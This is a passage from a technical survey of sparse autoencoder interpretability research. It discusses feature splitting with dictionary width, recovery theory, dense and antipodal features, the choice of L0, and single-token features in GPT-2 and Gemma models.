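The code length also leaves out the effort of explaining a feature. Two features that fire equally often take the same number of bits, even if one can be explained in a single word and the other needs a page of exceptions. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, someone still has to turn activation patterns into a statement in natural language. They also don't guarantee that an SAE's features are the true factors behind the data. Their account is best understood as an explanation of why sparsity alone goes wrong, and it offers a sensible way to choose between dictionaries,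 but it doesn't provide a test for concepts.

### What a wider dictionary adds

Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, found that widening a dictionary does more than cut the same information into smaller pieces. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and compared the features' decoder directions across dictionaries using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

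In the dictionary of width 1,536, 657 features had a similarity of 0.7 or less to every feature in the dictionary of width 768. Bussmann and Leask call these novel features. They call the other 879 reconstruction features, because these mostly represent information that the smaller dictionary already has. To check the distinction, they added each feature individually to the smaller dictionary and measured the change in reconstruction error. The error fell for 628 of the novel features and rose for 598 of the reconstruction features, because the smaller dictionary already supplied what the latter added. Adding all the novel features together cut the error by almost 10%.

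Novel features made up 43% of the wider dictionary in this comparison, although the post's summary gives about 35%. The exact share matters little, because Bussmann and Leask chose the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrarily, and 281 of the reconstruction features also reduced the error. Still, the main result is hard to explain by splitting alone, so extra width must also add information that the smaller dictionary lacked.

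However, a novel feature need not be a concept. The researchers' example fires on "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller dictionary, a feature for words such as "suggest" and "note", had a similarity of only 0.352, and the smaller dictionary reconstructed activations especially badly where the "make sure" feature was active. The feature clearly adds information, but on this evidence it may only recognise a phrase. Splitting can also produce good concepts. In a reply to a comment, the researchers reported that one weekday feature at width 768 had become separate features for Monday, Tuesday and other days at width 49,152.

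A dictionary of 40,214 features, built by combining the novel features from several SAEs, reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE with 98,304. However, these combined dictionaries have a higher L0 because they leave out the features that keep it low. One with 10,485 features had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of similar width.

A commenter concluded from the construction that, at any one width, some features are split too finely while others are too rare for the dictionary to have found them. Changing the width could therefore reduce one problem while making the other worse.

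### When an SAE recovers the true properties

Separate theoretical work assumes that activations are sums of true properties and examines when an SAE will find them. This is a stricter standard than a low loss. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a model stores three properties in two dimensions. The first property has its own dimension, and the other two share the second dimension in opposite directions. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), because the last two mostly cancel out. The SAE recovers strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest property now looks weaker than the first, and the third is missing.

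Yet the SAE reconstructs this activation exactly, using two active features when three properties are actually present, so its loss would be low. No other method could identify the three properties from the activation alone, because many combinations of them produce the same two numbers.

Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE with enough features can recover the true properties when these are so sparse that hardly any input contains more than one. In a simulation that stored 200 properties in 20 dimensions, each SAE feature responded to fewer true properties on average as the properties became rarer. They conclude that SAEs are approximation tools and that more width or sparsity won't separate features indefinitely. However, their simplified mathematics leaves out biases and the L1 penalty and uses the same weights for the encoder and decoder.

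Even when a perfect dictionary exists, training may not reach it. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two properties and two features, where only the more strongly activated feature can fire. If the first feature responds more strongly to both properties, it fires on both, and its best direction is a weighted average of the two. The second feature never fires. The loss could be lower if each feature fired on a different property, but small adjustments don't lead there, so gradient descent gets stuck.

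They prove that such traps exist for many groupings of properties. They call this "feature absorption", but it differs from the failure Chanin and colleagues describe, since here one feature takes on several properties instead of leaving a gap. The proof shows how one dictionary can contain both overly broad features and dead ones. It doesn't establish how often real training ends up in such a trap, and it again assumes extreme sparsity.

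Other results are more optimistic. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) presents a training algorithm that adjusts the encoder's biases and provably recovers all the true features if the data follow a particular statistical model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the most developed case for optimism in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, wider SAEs recover more of the true properties, starting with the most common.

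The intuition behind the theorem comes from vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could save effort by inventing one word for the pair, but they would then need a second word to cancel the sidewalk when describing a tree by itself. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" therefore serve them better. This argument works only if the two sometimes occur apart, which the theorem's main version makes an explicit condition. Properties that appear only together, in one repeated passage, don't meet this condition, so sparse training doesn't favor separating them.

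The theorem also requires a suitable L0, and it covers only part of the dictionary. If the frequencies of the properties follow a power law with exponent 2, the number of guaranteed entries grows with the square root of the width. For a width of 131,072, that number is 362 times an unknown constant. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations and think the guarantee could be strengthened, but the current one places no constraint on most of the entries.

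They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs of width 4,096 had a close match in every wider SAE, up to 131,072. SAEs trained on different datasets shared between 26% and 59% of their features, while PCA directions from different datasets rarely matched. This stability is good evidence that SAE features are not arbitrary products of a training run, but it is less useful for identifying concepts, because a feature for a common word could be just as stable. In Bussmann and Leask's dictionaries, a feature for "with" kept nearly the same direction when the width doubled.

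Splitting was also reversible. At width 512, one feature fired on 96% of the inputs with the prefix "ab", along with inputs for other prefixes starting with "a". At width 2,048, the best "a" feature fired on only 24% of the "ab" inputs, because a narrower feature had taken over most of them. At width 131,072, a general "a" feature again fired on 95% of the "ab" inputs, while a separate "ab" feature remained. This drop at the middle width disappeared when the narrower SAEs could use as many active features per input as the widest, which suggests the limit on active features had caused it.

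Peng and colleagues call the mixed features "molecules". When dictionary entries or active features are scarce, merging properties that tend to occur together into one feature can save both. One feature at width 4,096 fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and questions about the Transformers films and toys. These topics had separate features at width 131,072. Such a feature is part of an efficient code, although it doesn't match any single concept.

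The two theories differ mainly in what they assume about the language model, though they seem to give opposite advice about width. Peng and colleagues assume that any small combination of the properties the model stores can be worked out from the activation. The opposite directions in Cui and colleagues' example break this assumption, and no amount of width would recover the lost information. It is still unknown which description fits a language model's residual stream, which Peng and colleagues name as the natural place to test their predictions next.

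## Features that fire on a large share of inputs

In most dictionaries trained on language models, a small group of features fires on a tenth or more of all tokens, far more often than one would expect of a sparse code. Some researchers treat these dense features as defects. Others think a good dictionary should contain them, because a language model carries some information, such as position in the sentence, on nearly every token. Density alone doesn't show which view is right, so researchers have to examine what particular features do.

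### Scores that hide dense features

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team presented the case against dense features in 2025 research notes. They trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on one layer of Gemma 2 9B and scored the features' labels with a variant of the simulation test. In their JumpReLU dictionaries, the labels of features that fired more often tended to score worse, regardless of L0.

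Averaging scores over all features can hide low scores among the dense ones. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features and an L0 of 100, and 40 of the features have a density of 0.3. Those 40 make up 0.24% of the dictionary but supply 12 of the 100 features active on an average token. If they score 0.1 and all the others score 0.8, the plain average is 0.798, while weighting each score by the feature's density gives 0.716. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting this frequency-weighted score as well as the plain one. It describes a typical active feature rather than a typical dictionary entry, which is more useful to someone who enters a prompt and looks at which features fire.

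They also describe an extreme case in which each activation has *N* numbers and the dictionary has *M* features, with *M* much larger than *N*. Together, *N* of the features could reconstruct every activation, while each of the other *M* − *N* recognised one particular pair of adjacent tokens. The plain average score would be excellent because the lookup-table features would make up for the poor scores of the over-generic ones, even though nobody could interpret the features that did all the reconstruction.

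In practice, plain averages showed no clear pattern across the dictionaries the team compared, but frequency-weighted scores fell as L0 rose in nearly all of them.

Ordinary sparse training does little to prevent dense features. An L0 penalty depends only on the average density across features, so a dictionary with a few very dense features and many rare ones receives the same penalty as one with the same average in which every feature fires equally often. If a dense feature reduces the reconstruction error enough, training will keep it.

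Still, a low score only means a language model couldn't predict the feature's activity from a description of the text. A signal with no visible pattern in the text would also score badly, even if the model being studied depended on it.

### Mixing from too few features or too low an L0

A shortage of features can make each one less specific, as with the "molecules" that Peng and colleagues described. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer features than there are true properties merges correlated properties, and that the merging gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower. Reconstruction error causes this merging, whereas feature absorption comes from sparsity pressure.

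Reducing reconstruction error can make a feature fire on more inputs. For example, a dictionary might have one feature and no bias, with activations built from two perpendicular properties, A and B, each of strength 1. Out of 100 inputs, 10 contain only A, 10 contain both, and 5 contain only B. If the feature points along A, it misses B on 15 inputs, and the total squared error is 15. If it points between the two, with a component of 0.79 along A and 0.62 along B, the error falls to 7.2. But the feature now fires on all 25 inputs that contain A or B, so its firing no longer shows that A is present.

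Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found similar mixing in dictionaries that had enough features but allowed too few to be active at a time. In their smallest experiment, artificial activations contained two of five properties on average, and one property was positively correlated with the other four. They started an SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2. The features for those four properties each picked up a positive component of the fifth, or a negative component when the correlations were negative. For example, a feature for French poetry might come to include a negative Harry Potter component because the two seldom appear together.

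A larger experiment had 50 properties, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 5, every feature was mixed, especially those for common properties. Yet the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Researchers often choose between dictionaries by comparing their reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

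Setting L0 too high also harmed the SAE, but less than setting it too low. At an L0 of 18, the SAE learned some degenerate mixtures but still got many features right. It recovered fully when L0 started too high and decreased to 11 during training, but it kept many of the wrong features when L0 started too low and increased to 11.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated the number of active properties in a language model indirectly, since the true number is unknown. A feature direction that matches one property should be nearly perpendicular to most activations that lack it, whereas a mixed direction will overlap with many of those activations. In TopK-style dictionaries of width 32,768 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this overlap was smallest at an L0 of about 200 to 250. Simple classifiers that used only a few features also worked best near that L0.

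Most of the open dictionaries surveyed have an L0 below 100, and the range Google recommends for Gemma Scope 2 is also below 100, though these figures are for other models and usually much wider dictionaries. There may be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, most features overlapped even less with arbitrary activations than at 200, but another group overlapped much more, so L0 was probably too low for some features and too high for others.

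These results explain why features are imprecise better than they explain why some are dense. They concern the directions features learn rather than how often features fire, and a lower L0 reduces the sum of all the densities. The results are also hard to reconcile with the DeepMind team's scores, which mostly got worse as L0 rose. Scores based on text labels and scores based on classification can evidently favour different dictionaries, so adjusting L0 until one of them peaks won't identify which dense features are defects.

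### Dense directions in the activations

Sun and colleagues give the main defence of dense features. They first tested whether dense features come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained an SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace spanned by its dense features, which is the set of all vectors that combine their directions. They then removed the part of each activation that lay in this subspace and trained a new SAE on what was left.

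The new SAE learned very few dense features. In a control that instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, many dense features reappeared. The result was the same at widths of 16,384 and 32,768. Longer training didn't get rid of dense features. Their number levelled off within roughly the first 100,000 steps.

The experiment is good evidence that dense features respond to something in the language model's activations, but it doesn't show that this something has a meaning. If hundreds of rare properties each had a small component along the same direction, most tokens would have some activity along it. A feature pointing that way would therefore be dense, and removing the direction would remove the feature. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense features are noisy sums of this sort, and consider telling them apart from true dense signals an open problem.

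### Two features for one quantity

Dense features often come in antipodal pairs, which point in almost exactly opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compare feature *i* with every other feature *j*, using the cosine similarity of their encoder weights **e** and of their decoder directions **d**:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j).$$

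If both cosines are −0.95, the score is about 0.9. Two nearly identical features would also score highly, but no such duplicates turned up. Most features with a density above 0.3 scored over 0.9. The link between density and pairing also held in GPT-2, other layers of Gemma, and both TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries.

Dense features can come in opposing pairs because an SAE's activation values cannot be negative. Suppose a model represents how formal a text is on a scale from −2 to 2. The SAE needs one feature for the positive values and another, pointing the opposite way, for the negative ones. If the first feature fires at 1.5, the text is quite formal, and if the second fires at 0.5, it is slightly informal. Each might fire on 40% of tokens. A list of the first feature's firings would mix slightly formal text with extremely formal text, so it could easily seem to have no pattern. The feature's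 density would show only how often the text was on the formal side. Subtracting the second activation value from the first gives the text's position on the formality scale.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives pairs of opposite features from the training objective. A non-negative code splits a dense variable between two such features, but needs only one if the variable is absent from more than half of inputs. This is because the objective penalizes departures from the SAE's bias, but not the choice of bias.

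Suppose a quantity is 0 on 30% of tokens, 1 on 40% and 2 on 30%. With a baseline of 0, an SAE can represent it using one feature with an average activation of 1.0. With a baseline of 1, it needs two opposite features, but their activations add up to 0.6 on average, so the L1 penalty is lower for the pair. If the quantity is instead 0 on 60% of tokens and 1 or 2 on 20% each, the average is 0.6 for the single feature and 0.8 for the pair, so the penalty is lower for the single feature.

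In this example the quantity never goes below zero, yet the cheapest dictionary contains a feature for "less than 1". An antipodal pair is therefore evidence of a dense quantity, but the point at which one feature takes over from the other may belong to the dictionary rather than to the model. (The calculation assumes an L1 penalty. In the JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries that Sun and colleagues examined, a pair can still save a little, because neither feature has to fire near the starting point.)

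Several researchers have tried removing the restriction. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the largest activations by absolute value, whether positive or negative, so that a single feature can cover an axis such as male to female. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate positive and negative thresholds for the same purpose, and calculates that if a fraction *p* of features come in opposite pairs, the dictionary can be smaller by a fraction *p*/2. Merging a pair simplifies the description but makes the remaining feature denser. Two features that each fire on 30% of tokens become one that fires on 60%, so the number of very dense features could rise even as the dictionary improved.

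### What dense features respond to

Sun and colleagues sorted dense features into six classes, with an automatic test for each class. They mostly studied the width-16,384 Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They describe the tests' cutoffs as reasonable choices for illustration and don't expect the tests to be perfect.

| Class | Test for membership |
|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4, in either direction, with the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
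| Context-binding | When steering changes a continuation's topic, the change goes the expected way more than 75% of the time |
| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder's weight lies in the ten directions with least effect on next-token scores |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the feature most promotes, or most suppresses, begin with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | Knowing whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 |
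| PCA | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the first principal component of the activations |

The position features are probably the clearest case of a dense signal with a simple meaning. A model needs its position in the sentence to predict a full stop, so this information is useful on every token. In a small test, the researchers added newlines purely for formatting, and the features that track paragraphs did not respond to them. These features therefore seem to follow real paragraph breaks rather than newline characters.

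Alphabet features can look over-generic from their inputs while having a very specific effect. One fires on 16% of tokens, but 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. It concerns the first letter of the next token, not the current one, so a search for a common theme in the text where it fires would miss its role. In the last layer, 21 of the 114 alphabet features are dense. They make up about 20% of the dense features in that layer's dictionary, which implies a total of a little over 100 dense features out of 16,384.

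Meaningful-word features fit their description less well. Many dense features in early layers have an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Because both variables here are yes-or-no, the AUC is the average of the share of firings that fall on meaningful words and the share of non-firings that fall on other tokens. An average of 80% shows a real pattern with many exceptions.

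Nullspace features are the hardest to interpret from text, and the tokens they promote are mostly junk. A language model's final matrix turns the activation into a score for each possible next token, and some directions in the activation hardly affect these scores. Nullspace features lie partly along those directions. They can still influence the output because a step called RMSNorm first rescales the whole activation according to its overall size. A large component in an ineffective direction therefore shrinks everything else, which moves the next-token scores closer together and makes the model's prediction less certain (higher entropy).

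To test this account, Sun and colleagues removed the information along each strongly aligned nullspace direction and measured the change in entropy, using 50 random features for comparison. Some nullspace features had much larger effects than the random ones, especially feature 14325. Removing its pair lowered the entropy, and this effect shrank considerably when the researchers held the RMSNorm scale fixed, as expected if the signal works through rescaling. The pair's combined activation also correlated strongly with entropy.

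This is the best evidence that a dense feature with unreadable firings can have an identifiable function, but it doesn't extend to all nullspace features. They account for 40% of the dense features in the last layer, and some of them barely changed the entropy. Sun and colleagues can only speculate about what those features do, so classifying them as nullspace features describes the direction of their weights without explaining their function.

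In the PCA class, one antipodal pair of features reconstructs most of the activations' first principal component, the direction in which they vary most. These features have no obvious meaning. Changing the dictionary's width or L0 did not remove them or produce many more, so they are unlikely to result from one particular setting.

### Features whose topic changes

Context-binding features, which fire on a different idea in each text, are the hardest to judge. Within one text, the two features in an antipodal pair fire on different ideas, and the model may use them to track which idea is active.

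Sun and colleagues tested this by steering. They gave Gemma 2 2B a passage of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each feature in a pair fired. The model then wrote three continuations, one unsteered and one steered towards each feature. A second language model judged which feature's phrases each continuation resembled more, or whether this was unclear. For several pairs in the middle layers, most changes in judgement caused by steering were in the intended direction. For one pair in layer 13, the share was 81.5%. This figure excludes cases where the judgement stayed the same, so it doesn't measure how often steering worked.

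The judge found the match unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the phrases came from the same passage. When they came from other passages, the range was 53% to 80% for the 11 pairs reported. Some of that gap would appear regardless of what the features did, because a continuation of a passage about a casino will rarely resemble phrases from one about healthcare. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence, because that comparison uses phrases from the same passage for both features.

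For one such feature in layer 12, a language model shown five examples from a single text produced specific labels, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet, or trauma and its effects on children's mental health. When the five examples came from different texts, it gave more general descriptions, such as "Referring to a specific concept or phenomenon by its name".

A feature can represent a concept even if the topic it fires on changes from text to text. The word "here" refers to different places, but anyone who knows the rule for its use and the speaker's location can work out which place is meant. A context-binding feature would likewise represent a concept if a similar rule predicted which idea it would fire on in a new text. "The idea currently under discussion" isn't specific enough, because the two features in a pair fire on different ideas in the same text, and the rule would have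 to predict which feature fires on which idea. Nobody has yet found such a rule, so these features remain over-generic as descriptions of the input, though the steering results suggest that the model uses their directions.

### The unexplained half

Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense features, so the claim in their paper's title, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, is well supported for some dense features but still a hypothesis for most.

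Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a somewhat better rate on a much smaller sample. Brian Chen and Josh Batson examined the ten densest features in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to the outputs of several layers. They found plausible interpretations for six, mostly simple properties of wording or grammar, such as content words, commas and likely ends of sentences. They suspect that the other four have some interpretable role too. They were surprised that these features existed, because a dictionary of that size had ample room to split them into rarer ones. The interpretations are informal, and the team asks readers to treat them like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

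They found no antipodal pairs. The two features with the most nearly opposite meanings, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible ends of sentences or clauses, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. This doesn't contradict the results for SAEs, because a transcoder's directions describe what a layer adds, and there is no particular reason to expect two features that divide up an input to add opposite things.

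Some of the unexplained features may be meaningful only in combination. Suppose two quantities, *a* and *b*, are present on nearly every token. An SAE could reconstruct the activation equally well with one feature for each, or with one for *a* + *b* and one for *a* − *b*. If *a* and *b* were rare, the mixed version would need more active features, because an input containing only *a* would need both. When *a* and *b* are nearly always present together, both features are active anyway, so the sparsity penalty is nearly the same for the two versions. Sun and colleagues think this may be why their features for sentence position and paragraph position are hard to tell apart.

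According to Anthropic's summary of earlier work, dense features from different training runs spanned consistent subspaces but often pointed in different individual directions. If so, the subspace is a property of the language model, but the individual features within it are partly arbitrary. Labeling them one at a time may therefore fail even if the subspace as a whole represents something simple.

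### Penalising dense features

Smith and colleagues tried to remove dense features by changing the sparsity penalty. To the usual sum of the densities *p*ᵢ, they added a term that grows with the square of each density:

$$\lambda \sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right).$$

The constant *p*₀ sets the density at which the extra term starts to dominate. With *p*₀ at 0.1, a feature that fires on 30% of tokens incurs four times the ordinary penalty, while one that fires on 0.1% of tokens incurs only 1% more than the ordinary penalty. The team considered penalising only the squared density, but this would have penalised rare features too little and bunched all the densities around their average.

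The new penalty largely eliminated features that fired on more than about 10% of tokens and had little effect on the rest. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty but compared well with TopK dictionaries. Frequency-weighted interpretability scores also tended to be higher than with standard JumpReLU, though gated SAEs scored best at low L0. Beyond a certain point, the scores rose with L0, and the team couldn't explain why.

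They were unsure whether this was progress. They hadn't extensively tested the new dictionaries on practical tasks such as steering, and they suspected that the penalty might just split an uninterpretable dense feature into several rarer, equally uninterpretable ones. Such a split does lower the penalty. With *p*₀ at 0.1, one feature with a density of 0.3 incurs a penalty of 1.2, while three features with a density of 0.1 incur a total of 0.6, even if together they fire on the same tokens as the original.

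A commenter on the notes objected that if dense features together span a subspace that the model uses, splitting them could raise interpretability scores while making the dictionary less faithful to the model. For example, separate features for the beginning, middle and end of a sentence would fire less often and be easier to label than one feature that tracks position throughout, but they would hide the fact that the model keeps a single running quantity. If the dense feature were a noisy sum of unrelated properties, splitting it into those properties would be an improvement.

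The penalty treats both cases alike because it measures only density. Sun and colleagues suggest designing autoencoders that reserve part of their capacity for dense subspaces. This would stop position or entropy signals from competing with rare concepts for the same sparse features, but researchers would still have to work out which dense directions are meaningful.

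## Features that store frequent words and phrases

Many dictionaries also contain features that fire on a single word or phrase. Dooms and Wilhelm trace these to repetition in the training text. The phrase "of the" appears far more often than any particular idea about maritime law, and the SAE's loss counts every occurrence equally. They developed this explanation on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, and proposed a remedy.

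### How repetition shapes a dictionary

In GPT-2, the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Dooms and Wilhelm counted short runs of tokens in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. About 2,000 of these runs could appear in an SAE's training data more than a million times as often as an arbitrary run.

Frequency matters partly because activations depend heavily on the last few tokens, so a phrase like "of the" tends to produce similar activations in different texts. In GPT-2 small, the activation at the end of a long prompt was generally close in cosine similarity to the activation for the last three tokens alone.

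Activations can look alike because they all share a large component, so a second comparison is more informative. For about 38,000 prompts, Dooms and Wilhelm compared the final activation with the activation the model produces for each token in its vocabulary when given that token alone. The prompt's last token was the closest match more than 20% of the time at every layer of every model they tested, including Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

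A close match in this sense can still omit information the model uses. If the cosine similarity is 0.8, a scaled copy of the lone token's activation accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the full activation's squared length. The other 36% may contain everything the model has computed from the context. Dooms and Wilhelm point out that the short-phrase version predicts the next token much less accurately than the full activation.

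A feature lowers the average squared error by roughly the share of tokens on which it fires, multiplied by the error it removes each time. For example, a phrase feature that fires on one token in 1,000 and removes 2 units of error each time lowers the average by 0.002. A feature for an idea that comes up on one token in 100,000 would have to remove 200 units each time to lower it as much. Dooms and Wilhelm compare this to a known problem in statistics, where a model fitted by squared error to unbalanced data does well on common cases and badly on rare ones.

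### What the GPT-2 dictionaries contain

Dooms and Wilhelm mainly studied a public set of dictionaries called RES-JB, which has about 25,000 features per layer. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common two-token phrases. The groups overlap because one feature can do both.

In their most direct test, they gave the model each token in its vocabulary by itself, after the usual start-of-text marker, and recorded which features fired. At layer 8 of the model's 12 layers, 76% of features fired on at least one lone token. They then checked whether these responses predicted the tokens on which each feature fires in longer text. The lone token with the strongest response was a match for 39% of the responding features, and at least one lone token was a match for 66%. These are about 30% and 50% of the whole dictionary.

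Neither figure is a count of lookup-table features, because a feature that one token activates in the sweep may also respond to other words with the same meaning. A feature for fish, for example, would probably fire on "salmon" by itself, and "salmon" would turn up among its firings in ordinary text.

Of the first 21 features at layer 8, nine respond to one word or word fragment, such as "told", "Pier" or "recipe" (including its plural). Another four each respond to a set of tokens. One set is "weeks", "months" and "years", and another is "solved", "addressed" and "resolved". Either could be part of a concept or just a short list. A third set contains "Anglo", "Alred" and "Pf", which have no obvious connection.

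Reconstruction error provides separate evidence. If an SAE has memorised common tokens, it should reconstruct them most accurately. In layers 5, 8 and 11, the error on a lone token fell as the token became more frequent, and common tokens also activated fewer features. The pattern was weaker for two-token phrases, perhaps because the features for their individual tokens already account for much of the reconstruction.

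Dooms and Wilhelm compared dictionaries of increasing width by counting how many different tokens, each presented alone, strongly activated each feature. The narrowest lacked the capacity for features specific to individual tokens or small sets of tokens. Medium-sized dictionaries had features for several tokens each, and the widest had features for specific tokens. This is feature splitting, but here the features become more like stored words instead of more precise concepts.

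Some features at layer 8 didn't respond to any of 212,000 common phrases of up to six tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm found that these features showed more interesting semantic behaviour. The dictionary therefore seems to contain features for meaning as well, although they are a minority.

### Newer models and stricter counts

These estimates come from one small, old model and very few dictionaries. Dooms and Wilhelm anticipated the objection that a wide dictionary has room for some token features, and replied that researchers were still using dictionaries of about 25,000 features. That reply is out of date, since Google now recommends about ten times that width for its Gemma 3 dictionaries. Token features are less wasteful in a wider dictionary, but the comparison across widths gives no reason to expect them to disappear.

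A much stricter count on the same GPT-2 dictionaries gives a very different result. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 3.9 million features from six models. Their two main conditions for a single-token feature were that one complete word and its variants made up at least 60% of the feature's 20 strongest activations, and that the strongest activation exceeded the second strongest by at least 30% of its own value.

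In GPT-2 small, 364 of the 294,912 features qualified (0.12%), and 91% of those were in the first layer. The paper reports 1.48% because it divides the count from all 12 layers by the number of features in one layer.

Most of the gap between 0.12% and 35% probably comes from different definitions. Dooms and Wilhelm included word fragments and features shared by several tokens, whereas Cho and colleagues excluded fragments and most shared features. Dropping the complete-word requirement alone raises Cho and colleagues' count from 364 to 4,227. Taken literally, their rule about the strongest activation also excludes a feature that fires equally strongly on every "the", even though that is about as pure as a token feature can be. The 0.12% figure is therefore closer to a lower limit than an estimate of how many features store words.

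By the same measure, such features were less than a third as common in Gemma 2 9B as in Gemma 2 2B. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that the GPT-2 percentages shouldn't be applied to larger models.

By looser measures, many features in recent models are still tied to particular words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that in models including Gemma 3, 30% to 78% of the top candidates for reasoning features got more than half of their total activation from just 30 tokens. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 randomly sampled features from an ordinary SAE for Qwen3.5-9B. A feature passed if at least six of ten strong examples shared a stable meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Only 17.2% passed, though the rest weren't necessarily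 token features, because a feature with no clear pattern would also fail.

### A separate vector for each token

If an SAE spends features on common tokens because they reduce the error, supplying the token information some other way should free those features. Dooms and Wilhelm do this by adding one term to the decoder:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{v}_t .$$

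Here **v**ₜ is a learned vector for the current token *t*, taken from a table with one row per vocabulary token. The encoder doesn't change, so the features can still respond to anything in the activation. Since **v**ₜ already supplies much of what the activations for "the" have in common, a feature that supplied only that would reduce the error only a little.

The starting values matter a lot. Dooms and Wilhelm set each **v**ₜ to half the activation that the model produces for that token alone. They also halved the encoder's usual starting weights, so that the table and the features each began by reconstructing part of the activation. Each row of the table changes only when its token appears, so the table needs a much higher learning rate than the rest of the SAE, up to 100 times as high.

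At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, these tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Across the layers tested, they reached an ordinary SAE's final quality six to ten times faster. The method also helped on Pythia 1.4B, a model about ten times larger, although all the Pythia SAEs were undertrained. Replacing the activations at layer 12 with an ordinary SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for a tokenized one.

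A fair comparison is hard to define because the tokenized SAE for GPT-2 has a lookup table with 50,257 rows in addition to its 12,288 features. A commenter on the Dooms and Wilhelm post asked how an ordinary SAE would perform if it had as many features as the tokenized SAE's features and rows combined. In the nearest available test, a tokenized SAE with 6,144 features beat an ordinary one with 49,152. But training used only 130 million tokens, and the ordinary SAE was improving slightly faster towards the end. Dooms and Wilhelm agreed that a full-length comparison was worth doing.

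Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean better features. Fewer than 5% of the features in the tokenized SAEs fired on any lone token, so the table had taken over most of the job of representing single tokens. To judge the remaining features, Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 from each of five dictionaries without knowing which dictionary they came from. They scored complexity from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning) and consistency from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (no exceptions).

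| Dictionary | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| RES-JB | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Standard | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Standard, tokenized | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| TopK, tokenized | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The tokenized dictionaries did much better on complexity than the dictionaries trained alongside them, but only about half a point better than RES-JB. With 20 features per dictionary, that half-point difference could easily be chance, and the authors describe the results as preliminary.

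Dooms and Wilhelm's list of about 25 features from the tokenized TopK dictionary is also less encouraging than the averages. Only one feature has an overall theme, the plots of films. Eleven respond to short phrases or to particular words near punctuation, such as "shown that" and "found that", or a number followed by "feet". The lookup table accounts for single tokens but not for common phrases, so features still store those phrases for the same reason they would otherwise store common tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to phrases, which would take some engineering because there are so many. The tokenized SAEs also tended to have more dead features than ordinary ones, between 10% and 50% in layers 5 to 10.

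### When a token feature is accurate

The language model's activations carry information about the current token, even though the remedy treats it as clutter. Dooms and Wilhelm took activations from the ends of 128-token prompts and matched each one to the most similar trained vector in the table. This identified the last token correctly 88% of the time at layer 10 and 98% at layer 5. A dictionary that cannot represent the current token would therefore leave out information that is in the activation.

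A model may not use information that is present in its activations, so Cho and colleagues deleted single-token features and measured the effect. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer and dictionary, deletion significantly lowered the model's score for the feature's own token. This is less surprising given that they selected features for this test whose directions closely matched the token's embedding, the vector with which the model first represents the token. Whether a token feature seems necessary also depends partly on who trained the dictionary. In dictionaries from the LlamaScope family, the token returned to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, so the model could evidently manage without the deleted feature.

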